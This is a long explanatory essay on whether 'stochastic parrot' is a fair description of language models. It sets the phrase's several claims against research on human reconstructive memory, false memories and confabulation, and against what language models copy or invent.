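# Is "stochastic parrot" a fair standard for language models when human recall is also imperfect?

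## What "stochastic parrot" means and which claims it carries

To call a large language model a "stochastic parrot" is to claim that it joins words together according to how probable the combinations are, without any reference to what the words mean. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. "Stochastic" means random, but with definite odds. *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives the example of an opening hand in poker, where nobody can predict a single deal but a clear distribution appears over many deals. To parrot something is to repeat it without understanding it.

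The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a March 2021 research paper by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It beat "ChatGPT" in the American Dialect Society's vote for the AI-related word of 2023, according to *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. It is now a common criticism of AI, and people who think it is out of date often attack it.

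A common reply to the phrase "stochastic parrot" is that it holds machines to a standard that people also fail, since people misremember, fill gaps with inventions and repeat things they only half understand. This may be right about some of what the phrase covers and wrong about the rest. Saying that models get things wrong is different from saying that they mean nothing by what they say, and human error bears on the two charges differently. Sorting them out requires some knowledge of what the models do.

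### How a language model produces text

A language model estimates which piece of text comes next. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model turns this into a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. With invented numbers, the list might look like this:

| Next token | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
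|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| a | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | 0.07 | close to 0 |

The program then chooses one token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can sample, choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With the numbers in the middle column, sampling would produce "Sydney" about 15% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, and "Sydney" drops to about 4%. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. If it chose "Sydney", the later probabilities depend on that word too, and the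 passage may go on to describe, fluently, a harbour city with a parliament.

No separate step in this loop compares the sentence with Australia. Any connection between the output and Australia must come from the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in a large model, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The context is the text the model has in front of it now: the question, the conversation so far, and any document that a user or a search tool has added. People often fail to separate the two when they compare models with human memory. Answering from the weights is something like recalling, while answering from a document in the context is more like reading.

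The weights get their values in two phases. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and score its prediction of each next token. The score is usually a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. In the example, the penalty would be −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, if the document continued with "Canberra", and −ln 0.15, or about 1.9, if it continued with "Sydney". An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. The penalty depends only on which token comes next in the document, so a mistake in the document shifts the weights towards predicting that mistake.

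A model fresh from pretraining (a "base model") continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 opinion column, shows this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", which is invented history in the style of a textbook. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when people or automatic checks rate them highly.

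The column concludes that "stochastic parrot" fits only base models, and that it is simply false to describe ChatGPT as guessing the next word. This seems half right. A post-trained model still computes a probability for every token and produces one token at a time, so the loop above describes a current chatbot as well as it describes GPT-2. In a base model, those probabilities estimate how a document would continue. Post-training adjusts them to favor responses that earn good ratings, and raters reward accuracy among other things. "It predicts the next token" is therefore accurate about the output step but describes poorly what the training selects for.

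### The paper of 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is about the size of language models. Its subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and it lists recent models from BERT in 2019, with 340 million weights, to Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion. Most of the paper concerns the energy that training consumes, the difficulty of documenting text scraped from the web, the dominance of some groups' views in that text, and the research effort that goes into beating benchmarks. Press reports later linked Google's dismissal of Gebru and her co-author Mitchell to the company's alarm at the paper.

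Bender and colleagues introduce the phrase "stochastic parrot" in their sixth section, to explain why readers take machine text for a person's considered words. People who talk to each other share common ground, want to communicate something and keep track of what the other person is thinking. Readers bring the same habits to a stranger's text and build a partial picture of the writer as they go. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, so readers themselves supply the coherence they find. They define a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has met in training. The system relies on how likely the forms are to occur together, they write, "but without any reference to meaning".

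The reason offered for all three denials is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. In a line-by-line reading, Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic critic of AI, concedes that there is an easy rebuttal, since much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data preserve the form of that sharing but lose the intent behind it. He finds it hardest to accept the denial of any model of the reader, because post-training with human ratings calibrates the text to an imagined reader. That is a real difficulty, and it has grown since 2021, when this kind of post-training was still new.

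*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also warned about a use of language models that was still unusual. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview held in October 2024, Bender recalls that in late 2020 language models mostly served as components of other systems. In speech transcription, for instance, a model ranked candidate wordings by how likely they looked, while the content came from the speaker. She and her co-authors felt they were taking a risk by warning about models that generate text by themselves. This history matters for the charge about intent, because a transcript has a person behind it who meant something, however badly the software garbles it, while text generated by a model alone has no obvious person behind it.

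Similar phrases preceded "stochastic parrot". The philosopher Regina Rini had written of a "statistical parrot" in an essay for *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a 2020 symposium, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used "randomized parrots". Bender coined the exact phrase, and Garson reports that she confirmed this in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

The best-known retort came in 2022, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted on Twitter, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". In the *Unsafe AI for Education* interview, Bender interprets this as Altman diminishing what it is to be human so that he can make bigger claims for his systems. Whatever his motive, the line has at least two readings. He may have been making a claim about mechanism, that human speech comes from the same sort of process. Or he may have been making a claim about performance, that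 people have the same failings that critics mean by the phrase. Misremembering is evidence for the claim about performance. It shows that people get things wrong, but not how they produce sentences or whether they mean anything by them.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls a model a stochastic parrot may mean that it copies its training text (the copying claim), that it tracks only surface statistics (the surface claim), that its words refer to nothing (the reference claim), or that it has no communicative intent and is not accountable for its output (the intent claim). Each claim could be true while the others are false.

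Of the claims that "stochastic parrot" carries, Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase, are least committed to the claim that models copy, though that is what "parrot" suggests to most people. They do warn that models can reproduce personal information from their training text, and cite work in which larger models leaked more of it than smaller ones. But they present this as a separate risk that does not depend on text seeming coherent. When an interviewer for *Unsafe AI for Education* objected that models produce novel sentences, Bender replied that the word "stochastic" covers this, since the model parrots things back, but not verbatim.

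A person who misremembers a poem is not copying it, and a model that invents a court case is not copying one either. Such errors count against pure copying in both people and models. Human recall is more relevant to the copying claim, if at all, when people reproduce text exactly. An actor can recite a part word for word and understand all of it, so copying alone does not show a lack of understanding, though critics sometimes infer one from it. Whether the copying claim is true still depends on how much text a given model reproduces and under what conditions.

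According to the surface claim, a model learns which forms tend to go together and nothing more abstract. In the lecture slides *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) says nearly the same, that the model learns which letters and punctuation marks are likely to come next. The 2021 paper supported the claim partly with experimental evidence. Researchers had altered language tests to remove accidental cues, such as words that happened to go with the right answer, and Bender and colleagues took the results to show that the models had been relying on those cues rather than on understanding.

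Human error weakens only one argument for the surface claim. People sometimes reason that if a model makes a foolish mistake, it must have only surface statistics to go on. But people who understand a subject well also make foolish mistakes about it, so a mistake alone cannot establish the claim. A pattern of mistakes might still be evidence. For example, a system that goes wrong whenever the wording changes but the meaning stays the same seems to be tracking wording. Human error also cannot show that a model has anything beyond surface statistics, because that requires evidence about the model.

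The reference claim is about how words connect to things. Bender sees a language as a system of pairs, each joining a form to a meaning, and holds that a model's training text supplies only the forms. She and the linguist Alexander Koller had argued this in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable. The claim is compatible with excellent performance. A model could complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" every time, but on this view the word would refer to the city only for the reader.

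Human misremembering does not count against the claim that a model's words don't refer to anything, because people can only misremember things their words do refer to. A man who says that his sister married in June, when she married in May, is wrong about her wedding, which he could not be if his words did not refer to it. For the same reason, a model's errors are not evidence for the claim. If anything, they count against it, since calling an output a mistake already treats it as being about something. Bender recognizes this. One of her objections to "hallucination", the field's usual name for a false statement that a model presents as fact, is that the word makes the model sound mostly right and only occasionally wrong. On her account, the model only produces a likely next word, and when the result is true, it is true by chance.

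"By chance" seems too strong. Chance would be a poor explanation for nineteen correct answers to twenty geography questions. A model can be this reliable because true sentences about capitals are common in the training text and post-training rewards accurate answers. Bender can fairly maintain that such reliability falls short of reference, as a column of mercury can vary reliably with the temperature without making statements about it. Her objection still applies to the reply that people misremember too, because that reply depends on the person and the model standing in the same relation to the facts, which anyone who holds the reference claim denies.

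The intent claim has a psychological part, that the model is not trying to tell anyone anything, and a social part, that nobody is accountable for its words. Bender and colleagues join the two in a footnote about systems that steer a model's output towards a chosen topic or style. They argue that such steering is not communicative intent, and that one way to see the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Salvaggio's working definition rests almost wholly on the intent claim: "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability".

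Ordinary human misremembering does not weaken either half. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car still meant to report it, and the court can question her, show her a photograph and hold her to her correction. We distinguish an honest mistake from a lie by what the speaker intended, so calling something an honest mistake assumes that the speaker had an intention. Stronger challenges to the intent claim would come from unusual cases such as talk in sleep or delirium, where people speak fluently but nobody holds them to what they say.

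The social half also differs from everything else on the list because it is partly up to us. If a legislature made a company liable for what its chatbot tells customers, the footnote's test would give a different result for the same model, because the test mentions the deploying organisation. Accountability still matters, but it is a fact about institutions and a poor guide to what goes on inside the program.

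### Manheim's seven parrots

David Manheim's *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) instead distinguishes seven arguments under the label and assesses how well each holds up. The last column below lists them beside the four claims.

| Version | What the model supposedly lacks | Manheim's verdict | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Anything beyond the odds of one token following others | Dead | Surface |
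| Unreasoning | The internal operations that make up reasoning | Hard to defend as a blanket claim | Surface |
| Optimization-artifact | Competence that survives unfamiliar cases | Very ill or dying | Surface |
| Frozen knowledge | Genuine updating of beliefs | Dead | None |
| Teleological | Goals of its own | Ill | Intent |
| Social normative | Accountability and a social role | Caged and unkillable | Intent |
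| Spiritual | Some ingredient that no computation supplies | Unkillable | None |

Manheim is interested in whether models can reason, and therefore splits the surface claim into three. The split helps with that question because a model might use rich internal representations and still reason badly, a possibility that a single heading hides. Neither the copying claim nor the reference claim has its own row, although Manheim discusses in a note the older argument that training on form alone cannot yield meaning. Both omissions weaken a comparison with human recall, since memory research can contribute most on copying and least on reference.

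The frozen-knowledge version is the one most directly about memory. It holds that a model cannot really change its mind because its weights stay fixed after training. Manheim replies that models adapt to new information in their context and that newer designs can update their weights. People with severe amnesia may also form almost no lasting new memories, yet they still mean what they say. Being unable to store new beliefs is a serious limitation, but it is not the same as having nothing to mean.

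The Markovian version is false if it means that a table of word frequencies could do what modern language models do, but it is true in a strict mathematical sense. A Markov chain is a process in which the odds of the next step depend only on the present state, so any model with a limited context is a Markov chain whose state is everything in that context. That is too broad to be informative. The classic Markov models of language, called n-gram models, look back over only a handful of words. Manheim thinks that "haphazardly stitching together" describes those older programs and not modern ones. But Bender and colleagues also distinguish the two. They write that n-gram models usually predict from five words or fewer, while newer models take in much longer stretches and can seem coherent over paragraphs.

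Manheim's broader complaint is that critics with quite different commitments can all say "stochastic parrot" and appear to agree, and that a critic who loses the argument on one version of the claim can move to another without saying so. Defenders of the models also conflate these versions when they show that models compose new sentences, which refutes only the crude version of the copying claim, and then declare the whole phrase refuted.

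### What a description can rule out

Two of the people who coined the phrase wrote about it again in 2026. "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", Mitchell's essay from March, does not retract the phrase, despite its title. She says it was only ever meant to describe the language model, not the AI system around it, which may include search, other software and several models working together. Because people associate fluent language with intelligence, the framing was supposed to keep them from inferring that a fluent model is intelligent. She agrees with Bender that models use learned patterns to reproduce smaller spans of their training text wherever those are a probable continuation, rather than playing the text back verbatim.

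Mitchell's distinction considerably narrows what "stochastic parrot" applies to, since most people who use AI now use a system rather than a bare model. Salvaggio doubts that the rest of the system makes much difference to meaning. A chatbot with access to a live timetable can tell a traveller whether the train has left, but the train's position reaches the model as more text. That may be so, but the text changes because the train moves, which gives the output a link to the world that a model working from its weights alone does not have.

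In a May 2026 essay of "frequently unasked questions", Bender insists that the phrase describes how the models work and is neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis. She had said the same in *Unsafe AI for Education*, where she also explains that the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird. She adds that actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. In her view, saying that a language model has no inner life is "just a description", but saying so of people is insulting and dehumanising.

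One objection is that if nothing could count against the phrase "stochastic parrot", it carries no information and so cannot distinguish models from people or anything else. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges grants that the 2021 paper raises many valid ethical concerns but calls its claim about meaning either irrelevant or completely wrong.

As it stands, the objection would also rule out descriptions that do distinguish one thing from another. "A sundial has no moving parts" is a description, not a theory, and it predicts little about how well the sundial tells the time. It still distinguishes sundials from clocks, because anyone can open a clock and look. "Produces text by drawing tokens from a learned probability distribution" is the same kind of description. It is correct for language models, and anyone with access to the program can check it. The description leaves open whether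 something similar is true of human speech, which is a question for psychology.

But the second half of the definition, "without any reference to meaning", is the part that is supposed to set models apart from people. It is the conclusion of an argument, not something anyone can observe in the code. The argument is that meaning is more than form, that the training text contains only form, and that a system cannot get meaning from form. A critic can contest each step. The remark about inner lives does not follow from the sampling procedure either. Bender may be right on both points, but they need to be defended even if they are called descriptions.

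The original paper also made a more empirical claim than the later clarifications suggest. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". If this is a forecast, it should rule out some tasks. The Argument describes asking Claude to modify a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found the screenshot of the error message, diagnosed the fault and repaired it. A defender of the forecast can reply that this task must also have been approachable through form, but the forecast rules out nothing unless they can name in advance a task that is not.

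Salvaggio's *On Flocks* (2026) instead drops the forecast. It treats "stochastic parrot" as a technical description meant to help people judge what they could safely infer from the output, rather than an indictment of what the systems could do. On this view, a model can be very useful and still be a parrot. The position is consistent and is probably the most defensible form of the phrase. But if correct answers do not count against the description, hallucinations do not count in its favour, and critics who cite each new blunder as proof that a model is a parrot are relying on a version of the claim that its defenders have given up. For the same reason, pointing to human lapses of memory does not rebut the description.

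## Human recall as reconstruction

People who answer the "stochastic parrot" charge by pointing to human error draw on a well-supported view of memory. Most psychologists now think that people rebuild a memory when they recall it rather than replay a stored record. Someone trying to remember a dinner last month has a few surviving details, a general sense of how the evening went, and a lot of knowledge about dinners. A cue, such as a friend's question, brings some of this to mind. The person then puts together a plausible account, often without noticing which parts came from the evening and which from general knowledge.

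Much of the research depends on a distinction between verbatim memory, which keeps surface details such as the exact words of a sentence, and gist memory, which keeps the meaning. According to the summary of the theory in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025), people whose verbatim memory is weak rely on gist and prior knowledge, keeping the core meaning and filling in details that fit it. For example, many people picture the Monopoly mascot with a monocle, which he does not wear. One possible reason, according to the University of Chicago's *False Memories, explained*, is that a monocle belongs to the stereotype of a rich man.

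### Bartlett's folk tale

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran the classic experiments in Cambridge between 1913 and 1916 and described them in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He asked people to read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", twice at their normal speed. In the story, two young men are hunting seals when warriors in a canoe invite them to a battle. One of them goes. During the fighting, a warrior says that the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and decides that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

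Bartlett's readers wrote the story down from memory after about 15 minutes, then again at longer and longer intervals, in one case ten years later. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes the typical changes. Seal hunting became fishing and canoes became boats. Readers garbled the place names and later dropped them. They also left out or explained away whatever puzzled them. One reader decided "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and others took the black thing to be the man's breath or his soul. Most of the big changes appeared in the first retelling, which set the pattern for later ones.

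Bartlett mostly printed whole retellings and interpreted them. He published few totals, though he did report that over half of his readers had turned canoes into boats by the second retelling. For decades nobody managed to replicate the result. Bergman and Roediger (1999) did, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months. As time passed, their subjects forgot more of the story and distorted a growing proportion of the material, and at the long delays they added new statements.

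Ost and Costall (2002) argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's experiments could not show that memory is always unreliable, although textbooks often credit him with showing this. One reason is that he deliberately chose a story that English readers would find strange. They also point out that he recorded impressive feats of memory, including that of a woman who still recalled two of the story's proper names after ten years. Bartlett sometimes wrote that remembering is "hardly ever really exact", but in 1968 he said that he had never meant to call literal recall impossible, only to imply that it needs special conditions.

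Some of Bartlett's most striking examples also come from a different procedure, in which each person read the previous person's version, as in the game of telephone. In one such chain the "something black" became a black thing that rushed from the man's mouth, then his soul, then his spirit, and finally disappeared from the story. This is good evidence about rumours but poor evidence about one person's memory. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two procedures using word lists. One person's recall of the studied words stayed constant over repeated attempts, while recall passed from person to person declined markedly. Bartlett's readers did get worse with repeated recall, though other researchers had seen people improve. Wheeler and Roediger (1992), in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced the difference mainly to the interval between tests.

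### Exact wording fades before meaning

Bartlett's readers had minutes or years to forget the wording. In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs showed that people can lose it in under half a minute. She played recorded passages to students, interrupted them, and presented a test sentence that either matched one they had heard or differed from it. The students had to say whether it had changed. One passage, about the invention of the telescope, gave these four versions:

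| Test sentence | Change from the original |
|---|---|
| He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist. | None |
| He sent Galileo, the great Italian scientist, a letter about it. | Word order |
| A letter about it was sent to Galileo, the great Italian scientist. | Active to passive |
| Galileo, the great Italian scientist, sent him a letter about it. | Meaning |

When the test came straight after the original sentence, students were good at noticing all of these changes. After another 80 syllables of the passage, or about 27 seconds, they did little better than chance at noticing changes of form, but most still noticed when the letter's sender and recipient had been swapped.

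People do remember exact wording when they learn a text by heart, and sometimes when the wording itself matters. Keenan, MacWhinney and Mayhew (1977) found that people remembered the wording of jokes and personal digs from a real discussion much better than the wording of neutral statements.

The errors in Sachs's experiment are nearly the opposite of parroting, because the listeners remembered the meaning of a sentence but lost track of its form. To confuse two sentences because they had the same meaning, the listeners must have understood both, so at least some human misremembering is evidence of understanding.

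### A word that was never on the list

False memories can also arise within minutes of hearing a list of words. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott showed this in 1995, building on a 1959 study by James Deese. They read lists aloud to students, then asked them to write down the words they remembered without guessing. The words on each list were all associated with one common word that the list left out.

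Suppose a student hears a list of words related to "sleep": *bed*, *rest*, *awake*, *tired*, *dream*, *wake*, *snooze*, *blanket*, *doze*, *slumber*, *snore*, *nap*, *peace*, *yawn* and *drowsy*. The first five words tend to make people think of sleep, so the idea is active in her mind within a few seconds, even if she has not consciously thought of the word. By the end of the list, she remembers some of the individual words and has a strong impression that the list was about sleeping.

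As she starts writing, *drowsy* and *yawn* come easily because she has just heard them, and *bed* because it came first. *Sleep* comes to mind just as easily, and she has to decide whether she heard it or whether the other words made her think of it. It feels familiar and fits the list, so she writes it down.

Psychologists call this kind of decision source monitoring. It means judging where a remembered item came from, such as whether one heard it, read it or merely thought it. According to the theory that Marcia Johnson and her colleagues set out in 1993, people infer the source from other features of the memory, such as how much they can recall of a voice or a place, because they do not store a reliable label of origin with each memory. The inference usually works, but it can fail when a thought is vivid or a real experience was faint.

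In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, students wrote down the missing word for 55% of the lists. On a later recognition test, for lists they had already tried to recall, they accepted the missing word 81% of the time and words they had heard 79% of the time. Asked whether they remembered the moment of hearing each word or just knew it had been on the list, they said they remembered the moment for 58% of the missing words and 57% of the real ones.

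These rates depend heavily on the lists, which researchers choose because they cause errors. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and found large differences between them. The most effective lists produced false memories in 60% or more of subjects. The figures therefore show how easily a false memory can arise, but give little idea of how often people make such mistakes in daily life.

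Psychologists disagree about whether the student must grasp the theme of the list to make this error or whether links between individual words are enough. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* reports that people falsely recognised related words even when each list word had been on screen for only 20 milliseconds, which suggests that they need not reflect on the theme. If word associations are enough, this error is weaker evidence of understanding than the changes Bartlett's readers made. A system that learns from word patterns may also reproduce it more easily, and researchers have since given such lists to language models.

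### Leading questions

People can also take in false details after an event. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Some students were asked about the speed when the cars "smashed into" each other, while for others the verb was "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimate was 40.5 miles an hour with "smashed" and 31.8 with "contacted".

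This alone does not show that the question changed anyone's memory. Most people judge speed poorly, and an unsure student might have taken the verb as a hint. Loftus and Palmer therefore showed another film to 150 students and asked them a week later whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had read "smashed into", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. "Smashed into" more than doubled the number of errors compared with "hit", though about two-thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly.

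Loftus and Palmer thought the students had merged the question's content with their memory of the film. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza disputed this kind of explanation in 1985. They showed people slides that included, for instance, a hammer, and later mentioned a screwdriver to some of them. When everyone had to choose between a hammer and a wrench, the misled people did nearly as well as the others, so the suggestion had apparently not erased their memory of the hammer. People may instead accept suggestions about details they never noticed or have already forgotten.

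In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. People who answered these questions in a written survey later reported 22% of the false details, compared with 11% for a control group that had not seen the misleading questions. When a chatbot asked the questions and praised people for wrong answers, the rate rose to 36%, and it was about the same a week later. The experiment had no human interviewer, so it cannot show whether a person who gave the same praise would have done less harm.

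Researchers have led some people to remember whole childhood events that never happened. Chan and colleagues cite the "lost in the mall" experiment, in which 25% of participants reported a false memory of getting lost as a child, and a larger replication in which 35% did.

### Memories of 11 September

We might expect people to remember important events from their own lives better than films and lists. In the week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, psychologists across the United States began asking people how they had heard the news. *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) reports on the 202 people who answered that first survey and three later ones, about one, three and ten years after the attacks. The surveys included six questions about the moment people heard the news, such as where they were, what they were doing and who they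 first spoke to.

Hardly anyone said they had forgotten, but after one year only 63% of answers matched what the same people had said in the first survey. The figure then levelled off, at about 60% after ten years. One person first reported hearing the news from a morning television programme, but in every later survey said that a girl had come into her dorm room and told her. Such errors often mix up real moments, and in this case the girl may well have come in later that day. The surveys measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody could check the first answers. But people gave those answers within days of the news, so they are probably more accurate than the later ones.

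People were still confident in their memories. After ten years, 87% of those who rated their confidence averaged at least 4 out of 5, and their confidence had almost no correlation with their consistency (0.07). But nearly everyone was close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a correlation to appear. The correlation also compares different people, so it does not show that people were equally sure of each of their own answers.

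Confidence is also less misleading for everyday memories than for memories of dramatic events. On 12 September 2001, Talarico and Rubin asked 54 students to record how they had heard about the previous day's attacks and to describe a recent ordinary event (*Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, 2003). Over the following months, both memories became less consistent at about the same rate, but the students' belief in their accuracy fell only for the ordinary event.

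Hirst and colleagues also asked about public facts, and people often corrected their mistakes about these. The proportion who knew where President Bush had been during the attacks fell from 90% to 60% in the first year. It rose to 85% in the third-year survey, shortly after the release of *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a documentary that showed him hearing the news in a classroom. Mistakes about people's own circumstances were more likely to persist, presumably because no public source, such as a film, could correct them.

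### Confabulation

In its original medical sense, confabulation is a symptom of brain damage or disease in which patients give false accounts without meaning to deceive, usually to fill a gap in memory. The neurologist Armin Schnider has described a woman in hospital who insisted that she had to go home and feed her baby, and tried to do so, although her child was over thirty. On Schnider's account, such patients recall real parts of their past but cannot tell that these no longer apply.

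Psychologists also use "confabulation" for false explanations of one's own behaviour. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. Asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow, which his left hemisphere had not seen. He explained at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

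Healthy people can do something similar. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than about a quarter including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. People who missed a switch explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

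The earrings cannot have been his reason. Johansson and colleagues also found few differences between explanations of switched choices and of real ones, which makes it doubtful that people were reporting their actual reasons even when nobody had tricked them. Still, the faces were often similar, the choice had no consequences, and some people may have taken the question as a request to say something nice about the photograph in front of them. The experiment shows that a fluent, sincere explanation can be false, but it did not measure how often people are wrong about why they took a job or ended a marriage.

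### What people do well

Most of these experiments were designed to cause errors, so they exaggerate how often people make them. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) instead tested people's memory of real, verifiable experiences after delays of days to years. People forgot a great deal, but 93% to 95% of the details they volunteered were correct, far more than memory scientists had predicted in a survey.

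One likely reason is that people can choose what to report and have some idea of what they know. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked students general-knowledge questions and, when they could not answer, asked whether they felt that they knew the answer. He then gave them a multiple-choice test on the questions they had missed. Students picked the right answer about three-quarters of the time when they had felt that they knew it, and a little over 40% of the time when they had not. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. These feeling-of-knowing judgements were far from perfect, but they helped predict which answers students would recognise.

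The tip-of-the-tongue state is a strong form of the same feeling. Roger Brown and David McNeill (1966) induced it by reading out definitions of uncommon words such as "sextant". Students who felt they were about to recall the word guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. They knew they had not yet found the word and could reject similar ones that came to mind.

People can also sometimes say "I don't know" very quickly. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey (1981) had people memorise simple facts about what various characters owned, along with a few statements that something was unknown. Participants answered "don't know" faster about things the statements had never mentioned than about things they had learned were unknown. This suggests that people first check whether anything relevant comes to mind and stop searching if nothing does.

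The weakness of this method is that something wrong may come to mind. Asher Koriat (1995) found that the feeling of knowing is not a good guide on questions that lead most people to the same wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, many people think of Sydney straight away and have no reason to keep searching. False memories can mislead people in the same way. According to the University of Chicago overview, people usually feel less certain of inaccurate memories, but repetition or reinforcement can make them more certain.

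The psychologist Daniel Schacter sorts memory's failures into seven "sins", including forgetting, absent-mindedness, suggestibility and persistent unwanted memories. He argues that they are by-products of a system that mostly works well. Someone who stores the gist of many dinners can handle a new one without recalling every past meal, but will sometimes attach a detail to the wrong dinner. Forgetting old, unused information also makes current information easier to find.

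There is some evidence for this. Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere (1996) gave word lists like the one for "sleep" to patients with amnesia. The patients recognised fewer of the listed words than healthy people did, but they also falsely recognised fewer of the related words that had been left out. This is what one would expect if the error depends on abilities that healthy people use to remember. Schacter has also argued that people recombine pieces of past experience to imagine the future, and studies of amnesia support a connection between memory and imagination. Demis Hassabis and colleagues (2007) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, and found that most struggled to imagine new scenes in any detail.

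The by-product argument is more convincing for some errors than for others. People clearly benefit from remembering what a list was about, but it is harder to see how they benefit from staying certain about a mistaken memory of 11 September while their confidence in ordinary memories falls.

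## Copying and invention in language models' recall

People mostly remember the gist of what they read and forget the wording. A language model can reproduce one text almost word for word and invent the title of another. The result depends partly on whether the model is drawing on its weights or its context.

### Weights and context

Most current models are transformers, a type of network that builds its representation of each word from a weighted average of the earlier words in the context. A context can hold tens of thousands of words, sometimes millions, and the early ones do not fade as the text goes on. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes this as a near-perfect short-term memory. When a passage appears twice in a text, models give the repeated words a probability close to one, while people predict them less accurately.

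The weights are more like long-term memory. Training adjusts them in small steps, so a model usually needs many examples to learn something. *Position* (Park, 2026) argues for giving models a separate memory for facts and events. It compares learning through training to the way people form habits, and contrasts it with their ability to remember an event vividly after living through it once. But Oh and Linzen cite models that memorized a passage after only a handful of exposures.

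Recall from the weights fails when a fact was missing from the training data or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it well. The model will then often give a plausible but wrong answer, unless post-training has made a refusal likely.

Recall from the context can fail because the text there is wrong or because the model handles correct text badly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the question, but models receive words as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. A related model that reasons at length before answering spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Adding a reliable document to the context can correct an error that comes from the weights, but it does little for a model that cannot properly use the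 text it already has.

### Measuring what a model has memorized

A model has memorized a piece of training text if its weights store that text in some form. Researchers can't read the text directly from the weights, so they usually test for extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text in its output. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) stresses that memorization and extraction are different, because a model may have memorized text that it never reproduces.

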